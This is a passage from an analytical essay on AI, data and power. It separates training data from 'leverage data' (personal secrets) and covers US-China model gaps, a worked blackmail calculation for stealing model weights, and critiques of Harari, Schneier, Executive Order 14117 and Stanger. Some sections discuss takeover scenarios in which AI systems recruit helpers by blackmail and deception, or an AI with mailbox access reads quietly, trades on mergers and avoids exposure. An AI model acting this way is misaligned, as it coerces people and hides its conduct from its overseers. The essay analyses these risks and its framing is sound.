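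*Messier than Oil*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined whether China's data would give it a military lead. It concluded that the total volume of data is a poor guide, and that the advantage goes to the first country to clean, label and organise data for a particular application. It also concluded that commercial data would seldom help with weapons. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report, gives the example that records from civilian cars would not help train a self-driving tank to drive through a shelled landscape.

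Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, said in the center's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* that data is not "a general-purpose resource". That claim is weaker now, because training on ordinary text improves language models at a very wide range of tasks. But much of this text is on the public web, where American and Chinese developers can both collect it.

Others still thought China's data would be decisive. CNAS's *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War* (2021) called data "the oil of the 21st century" and argued that Beijing was already beating the United States and its allies in the competition for it.

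### Where the race stands in late 2026

China has become a close competitor but has not overtaken the United States at the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capability index. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by 7 months on average.

Other measures show a smaller gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford's finding that the two countries' models have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The two figures come from rankings that use different tests, so they don't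 show that the gap widened between March and June.

Recent explanations of the gap between American and Chinese AI models mostly cite factors other than consumer data. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American labs' plentiful Nvidia chips with Chinese companies' more efficient methods. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, far more than in China.

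*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of them is Meituan, a food-delivery company with the sort of data that impressed Lee. In June 2026 its LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul was most impressed that Meituan had trained it entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, which had no food-delivery data.

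Lee's two-year forecast was about business use of AI. It would have been wrong about the most capable models, but model rankings are weak evidence of which country uses AI more widely. China's huge supply of consumer records was not enough to put it ahead in the race for the most capable models, though a shortage of chips could have hidden a real advantage in data.

### The case for leverage data

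Leverage over just a few people may be enough to give a strategic advantage. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If three generals will decide whether the army moves, damaging secrets about all three could be more useful to plotters than a slightly more capable AI model. The leverage also doesn't need to last, because plotters who have already taken the capital may not care if the secrets become public the next day.

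Participants in Grace's discussion cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a small group gaining a decisive advantage. Cortés and Pizarro held the opposing leaders hostage, which shows how much can depend on a few people. But the Spaniards also had many local allies, and diseases they brought killed much of the population. Controlling rulers by force is also more dependable than blackmailing them.

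A modern blackmailer might do better to target an engineer at an AI lab. If one engineer can copy the weights of the lab's best model, a secret about that engineer could let a government with a mediocre AI programme catch up overnight. The government would still have the model after the engineer confessed and the secret lost its value. This is probably the strongest case for leverage data, because the government could use a fact about one person to gain general AI capability.

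How well such a plan works depends on how many people have to give in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target gives in with probability 0.6, refuses quietly with probability 0.2 and reports the approach with probability 0.2. A blackmailer who needs only one of five engineers, and approaches them one at a time, has about a 75% chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. A plotter who needs all five officers in a group succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A lab can lower the blackmailer's chances by requiring several people to approve access to the weights, because more than one person would then have to give in.

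A target also has reason to comply only if complying would harm them less than exposure. Suppose exposing an affair would harm a colonel as much as losing $100,000, and the colonel would pay $5 million to avoid prison. If joining a coup carries a 20% risk of prison, the expected harm is equivalent to losing $1 million, ten times the harm of exposure. The colonel should therefore refuse, even if certain that the blackmailer would reveal the affair after a refusal and keep it secret otherwise. A blackmailer could instead start by asking for something small, such as a copy of a duty roster. Handing it over might be a crime, which would give the blackmailer a more damaging secret to use next time.

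An organisation can also replace somebody who has become vulnerable. If the colonel confesses, the army can put another officer in command, and the blackmailer has to start again. But once the weights have been stolen, removing the engineer doesn't get them back.

### What the takeover arguments assume

Forethought mainly argues that AI could let leaders rely on fewer people, not that it could give them more leverage over people. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought warns that AI systems could replace these people and obey a single leader, that somebody could build AI systems with secret loyalties, and that a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful models. A leader with an army of obedient robots would not need to blackmail generals, so leverage over officials would be most useful before automation had gone that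 far.

Personal records play a secondary role in one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, in which a head of state uses AI to win elections, watch the population and selectively prosecute opponents. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. A government may have held everyone's tax records for years without having time to read them. Cheap AI labour could let it search them for mistakes and then prosecute only its critics.

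Holden Karnofsky's essay Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers a different danger, that AI systems themselves might turn against humanity. Karnofsky argues that they could win even if each was no smarter than a person, because there would be so many of them. The essay assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run a copy for

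10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

Karnofsky imagines these systems recruiting human helpers through blackmail, manipulation, deception and genuine promises. The systems would first try to get property and servers that nobody could shut down. Most of the demands could be small, and any willing helper would do, so the limits on coercing a colonel would matter less. But the systems could also pay somebody to rent a server without knowing anything embarrassing about them. Karnofsky adds that threats against political leaders or the heads of AI companies could open up further strategies, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

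Whether influence over people could be decisive without force is an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its research questions whether a national AI project could win through propaganda, manipulation and persuasion. Personal facts had a small effect in the persuasion experiments, which gives little support to the idea, but those experiments didn't involve real secrets or much more capable models.

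### Four possible holders

The three conditions give different results for different holders. In this table, "rivals" means anyone who might want to stop the holder.

| Holder | Can rivals match it? | How large is the effect? | How long does it last? | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with a secret training set | Usually, with substitutes | Moderate, unless AI progress speeds up sharply | Perhaps months | A commercial lead |
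| A state with files on its officials | Rarely, inside the country | Large at home, small abroad | As long as the state keeps collecting | A strategic advantage at home |
| An AI system with live access to many mailboxes | Only with similar access | Possibly very large | Until somebody cuts off access | A strategic advantage, if it stays hidden |
| A capable system with no private data | Only with an equally capable model | Depends on its lead | Until rivals catch up | Decisive only with an enormous lead |

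The conclusion about the developer is supported by the most evidence. Researchers have measured the gap between closed and open-weight models and tested several substitutes for missing data. But all of this evidence comes from a period when several developers have progressed at similar speeds, so estimating how likely a secret dataset is to suddenly accelerate one lab's progress is a matter of judgement.

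A state has an advantage over a private blackmailer because it often controls the prosecutors, so it can make exposure almost certain for officials who refuse and very unlikely for those who obey. In the earlier example, the head of sales would pay a private blackmailer at most $30,000 to avoid $100,000 of harm. If the chance of exposure were 95% after refusing and 5% after complying, the head of sales would pay up to $90,000.

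The files could also give officials a shared reason to get rid of the leader. But the officials would have to trust each other enough to plot, and surveillance makes plotting dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime", though this is a judgement rather than an experimental finding. Files on a state's own officials would do little to stop a foreign army, so they couldn't give a decisive advantage on their own.

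An AI system with access to many mailboxes could use leverage data in more ways than a blackmailer with one stolen archive. The blackmail and phishing experiments don't show whether a system could coerce or deceive people across thousands of organisations without anyone noticing. If each threat independently had a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, 100 threats would have a 63% chance of exposing it.

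Such a system would have more to gain from reading quietly. For example, it could learn about mergers before they were announced and make money by trading on the news, without alerting the people who wrote the emails. It could keep the money after losing access to the emails. This assumes that the system can combine what it learns from different mailboxes. In an ordinary office product, each copy might see only one customer's email, and separate copies would have no common plan unless somebody connected them or they found a way to coordinate.

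A capable system without private data could acquire some. Models can already gather facts from public posts and identify some anonymous writers, and a system that was much better at hacking could break into the mailboxes. A file of secrets is useful only to somebody who can act on it. Capability is therefore the more flexible starting point, though a person with the right secret might obtain capability too, as in the case of the blackmailed engineer.

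The evidence on current models doesn't show that any system could gain a large enough lead to dominate the world. Whether one could depends mainly on how fast AI improves and whether rivals can keep up. A lack of private data would handicap a system most against a few careful opponents, such as a board that discusses its minimum price only in person and never writes it down.

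## Where arguments about AI power confuse the two

Warnings about AI and power often switch between data that gives leverage over people and data that makes AI more capable. People commonly treat data as a single quantity, assume that whoever holds records can use them, treat a trained model as if it still contained its training records, or assume that a very capable system already knows particular people's secrets. Careful writers also make these mistakes, usually when they compress a better argument into one sentence.

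### One word for two things

Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that China had built its AI ambitions on "massive troves of intellectual property and sensitive data", according to Fortune (2023). On another occasion, he called the stolen data "perfect for training machine learning models", according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI officials warn of 'unparalleled' threat from China and AI*. He said China could now "close the cycle" by using what it had stolen to power even stronger hacking.

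Stolen source code can help a model learn to find flaws in software, and a model that finds flaws can help steal more code. Stolen personnel files help a hacker by showing whom to impersonate, but they would teach a model very little about hacking. If both are called "data", everything stolen seems useful both for training the model and for stealing more.

The historian Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, turned a similar idea into a formula:

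B × C × D = AHH!

In Harari's formula, B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and the result is "the ability to hack humans". Harari uses "hack" to mean understanding people better than they understand themselves, and so being able to predict and manipulate them.

Harari's formula multiplies its factors, so if any factor is zero, the result is zero, and files alone give no power. Harari says this is why the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack millions of people, however much they wanted to. He also imagines a future North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. In this scenario, anyone whose readings show anger while they clap at the leader's speech is sent to the gulag.

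The bracelet needs two sorts of data. To learn what anger looks like, the state needs measurements from many people whose feelings it already knows, which is training data. It also needs live measurements from the person who is clapping, which is leverage data. Harari's D stands for both, but neither can replace the other. Suppose the state has measurements from a million volunteers and none from a certain minister. Measuring another million volunteers would double D, and by the formula would double the state's power over the minister, about whom it still knows nothing. A better version would be

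power over a person = B(T) × C × P

where T is data about people in general, B(T) is what the state has learned from it, and P is data about that person. If P is zero, no amount of T helps. Even this version is too generous, because it implies that a thousand times more computing power can make up for having a thousandth of the personal data. No computer can recover a bribe that nobody recorded.

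Some leverage also requires no knowledge of biology. Harari warns that somebody in San Francisco or Beijing might know every politician's "corrupt dealings". Proof of a bribe was enough for blackmail long before computers, but Harari's formula gives zero whenever B, biological knowledge, is zero.

Harari's term "data-colony" has the same double meaning. He first applies it to countries that AI leaves behind while wealth gathers in a few high-tech hubs, and then to a country whose politicians, judges and journalists have no secrets from a foreign power. A country could easily be in one of these situations without being in the other.

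### Holding records and using them

In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting programme associated with Elon Musk, gained access to databases across the US government. The security expert Schneier (2025) warned in *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* that "data is power" and that anyone who holds data about individuals has some ability to manipulate them.

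Schneier follows the slogan by saying that the power of data depends on how its holder has organised it, and that keeping it in separate agencies limits what anyone can do with it. Without that qualification, the slogan equates having records with being able to use them. A tax return gives a home address, and a Medicare record may reveal treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. A blackmailer who connects the two knows whom to threaten and where to find them. Schneier also points out that AI reduces the difficulty of searching large volumes of data, which used to be a major limit.

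Schneier's testimony includes an example of people who had records but misread them. DOGE affiliates claimed that people over 150 years old were receiving Social Security benefits. He blames the claim on the way COBOL, an old programming language, handles dates. A blackmailer who misread a medical code in the same way would threaten somebody over an illness they never had.

Having data comes closest to having power when someone else has already organised the records. In 2015, China obtained the forms that American government employees fill in when they apply for security clearances. Each form included a name and a detailed personal history, so much of the work of matching records to people was already done.

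### Models and their training records

Schneier also warns that training AI on government data creates a "permanent, untraceable record", because AI tools "can access and return their training data". This is partly true, since models memorise some passages and their developers can't easily list which ones. But a model may return some of its training data, whereas an AI tool with a live connection to a database can return any record in it. The same distinction applies to the Justice Department's example of a chatbot that can disclose health records.

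The difference affects what a government should do after a leak. Suppose someone copies a million tax returns to an outside server and trains a model on them. For most of the taxpayers, the copied files are the greater danger, and destroying the model would not remove them.

### Secrets that intelligence can't supply

Stories about superintelligent AI often give the system detailed knowledge of the people it deals with. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one way such a system might manipulate someone. It would simulate the person's brain, try many messages on the simulation, and use whichever worked best. But to build the simulation, it would need an extremely detailed record of that person's brain, which being good at reasoning doesn't provide.

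AI Impacts makes a different objection, based on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that even arbitrarily high intelligence could not remove all uncertainty of this kind.

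This is a good argument against plans that depend on a person's exact response. It has less force against blackmail, because a blackmailer only has to predict that most people would pay to keep such a secret quiet. The blackmailer still needs the secret, so missing data is an obstacle to both kinds of plan.

Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that AI systems may have plenty of data and still lack what they need, for example about North Korea. Brenner recalls that before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without U-2 spy flights over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. A cleverer analyst with the same files might have been less confident, but still could not have seen the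 missiles.

The assumption is more reasonable if it means that a very capable system could discover the secrets by hacking a mailbox or inferring them from public posts. An argument should then include that step, because defenders can try to block it.

### Executive Order 14117

President Biden's Executive Order 14117, *Preventing Access to Americans' Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), is the clearest official statement of both dangers. The Justice Department implemented it through a 2025 rule on data sales.

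Biden warned that hostile countries could use AI to pick targets for espionage or blackmail by "recognizing patterns across multiple unrelated datasets". One dataset might show that a phone is near an intelligence agency on weekdays, and another that its owner has gambling debts. This is a claim about data that gives leverage over people, because the AI has to read and connect the records but nobody has to train it on them.

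He also warned that these countries could use bulk data to create and refine AI, "thereby improving their ability to exploit the underlying data". This claim is about training data, and it describes a real feedback loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign agency has records on 200 million American adults, 50,000 of whom secretly work for the government. Its model correctly flags 90% of the 50,000 but also flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 45,000 secret employees and about 2 million other people, so only 2% of its flags are right. If training on the records cuts the 1% to 0.01%, the model wrongly flags only about 20,000 people, and 69% of its flags are right. Each secret employee the agency confirms then becomes a labelled example for the next round of training.

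The gains from such a loop can level off. If the first round improved the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. The agency also has to check its matches, because a model that trains on unchecked guesses may reinforce its own mistakes.

This loop improves skill at matching these records, not general capability. If the agency turned its records into text at 1,000 tokens per person, it would have 200 billion tokens, or 1.3% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. By the scaling law described earlier, adding that much average text would lower a model's loss by about 0.0002 to 0.0003. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the records repeat the same few fields for everyone.

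Records can be much more useful for specialised models, such as those that predict illness. The Department of Justice warns that large collections of genomes could help a country develop bioweapons. A developer could train a model for that purpose on genomes that have no names attached.

The Department gives much better evidence for the danger of leverage data. It cites the investigations that tracked phones at military bases and a study showing that foreign buyers could get sensitive data on American military personnel from brokers. To show that the threat is urgent, it quotes two statements about AI development. A House committee wrote in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party wants to "collect data on Americans to advance its AI goals". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2024 that China "understands the value of data to AI" and had increased the supply of good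 data at home. These statements describe China's intentions and policies but don't measure how much American records have improved a Chinese model, and the Commission's is about data within China's own AI industry.

The official wording nevertheless became stronger. Biden wrote that the risks "may be exacerbated" when countries use the data to develop AI. The following winter, the Department of Justice wrote in a press release, *Justice Department Issues Final Rule Addressing Threat Posed by Foreign Adversaries' Access*, that countries of concern "are increasingly using" the data for this purpose. Classified evidence might justify the change, but the press release gives no evidence for it.

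The order also covers some data about federal staff and sites "regardless of volume". This makes sense for limiting leverage over people, because a single general's location history can be dangerous, but not for slowing down AI training.

### What government records would give an AI company

Others feared that DOGE's access would benefit an American company. In *DOGE threat*, the political scientist Stanger (2025) worried that the records could reach xAI, Musk's AI company. "Since information is power," she wrote, giving so much data to a private company with a political agenda is a profound challenge to the republic. The White House press secretary said that nobody was using the records to train Musk's models.

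Stanger makes a serious case that these records are valuable for training. Medicare records show which treatments patients received and what happened to them, whereas people's posts show what they say about a treatment or a policy. Government records also follow standard formats, cover people who never go online, and continue for decades. A token count doesn't measure these advantages, and a model could learn things from a few billion tokens of reliable outcomes that it can't learn from trillions of tokens of opinion.

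That supports the prediction that forecasts in medicine or finance will improve, but not Stanger's claim of an "almost insurmountable advantage" in building AI generally. Records of outcomes can also mislead. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who take it may die at a higher rate than those who don't, even if the drug saves lives.

Stanger then moves from better models to influence over elections. She expects that a company could influence behaviour at the population level even without people's names. It might, but in the political persuasion experiments, facts about each participant added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. A company that wanted to sway voters would probably gain more from a generally more persuasive model than from voters' tax records.

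*Musk's DOGE and the Data Rush*, a self-described speculative essay by Reid, considers surveillance archives instead. Reid argues that rivals can buy chips and hire researchers, so "data remains the ultimate differentiator", and that intercepted conversations would be a new source of varied human language when public text is running short. Reid estimates that American agencies hold several petabytes of surveillance data. One petabyte of plain text, at about four bytes per token, would be 250 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the estimated stock of usable public text. Adding it all to a 15-trillion-token dataset would lower the loss by roughly 0.02 to 0.05, which is a real gain. But such archives also contain call logs and other records that teach a model little about language, so they could be much less useful for training than their size suggests. Their size also doesn't measure how much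 leverage they give over people, since a single phone call might be enough.

### Why the confusion persists

The same organisations often collect both kinds of data and keep them in the same archives. An agency that steals a company's email gets the finance director's secrets along with thousands of routine threads, without having to decide in advance which it wants. Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that China's meal orders and mobile payments would help it win the AI race also relied on the word "data", which covers both kinds.

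Advertising makes the two kinds of data especially hard to separate. The Department of Justice notes that Meta can start from a list of 1,000 customers, only 100 of whom need to come from any one country, and find a "lookalike" audience of millions. Meta's system learns from the 1,000 customers what a likely buyer looks like, then uses Meta's profiles of everyone else to pick out the individuals who fit. The advertiser pays for the combined result, so neither the advertiser nor Meta has to work out how much each kind of data contributed.

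Governments also tend to focus on one of the two. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, told the Trivium China Podcast in 2026 that the US government discusses data almost exclusively as a security risk. It has acted on telecom equipment, port cranes and car software to keep sensitive data from reaching China. China's State Council, by contrast, named data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Schaefer takes this to mean the state accepts responsibility for helping companies get data, as it does for labour and finance.

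China is therefore building a market for data. Local governments have set up exchanges where companies can shop for datasets, and officials are testing a registry of who may use which data. Some state banks accept data as collateral. In August 2024, a bank in Chongqing lent 1.3 million yuan to a company that works on smart cities, after a trading platform certified the value of its data. The results so far are modest, and most sellers on the exchanges are state-owned companies.

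The American approach suits leverage data, which does harm when it reaches the wrong holder, while the Chinese approach suits training data, which many companies can use at once. The Chinese approach also covers data that firms use without any AI. Both countries have to consider both kinds of data. Schaefer suggests pooling records of machine failures from many factories, which would make a good training set. But a customer who could tell which factory's machines kept breaking down could use that to bargain for a lower price. China also has some of the world's strictest rules on sending data abroad. Schaefer thinks they are meant to make trade safe, but that officials have made them too strict for their own goals.

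### One argument, premise by premise

Stanger's argument moves from training data to power over society in a few steps, which makes it a good one to rewrite. The table lists the kind of data each step needs. Its last row adds coercion, which worries Schneier more than it worries Stanger.

| Premise | Data it needs | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Government records show what happened to whole populations over decades | Training data, mostly without names | Strong |
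| Training on them greatly improves forecasts of health or spending | Training data | Plausible, but Stanger cites no test |
| Rivals can't make equally good forecasts from other sources | Exclusive training data | Stronger for tax returns than for medical records, which hospitals also hold |
| Hospitals, investors and cities come to depend on the company | No private facts about them | Depends on competition and contracts |
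| The company sways voters with personalised messages | Leverage data on each voter | Weak, given the small effects in experiments |
| The company coerces a judge or an official | Leverage data on that person | Plausible for some targets, with no training needed |

The argument now leads to two separate dangers, a company that dominates forecasting and a company that has a hold over particular people. Removing names from the records would do little to prevent the first, but could prevent much of the second if nobody could put the names back. Sharing the records with every developer would end the company's lead in forecasting, but it would also give many more people a hold over the judge if the records included the judge's medical file.
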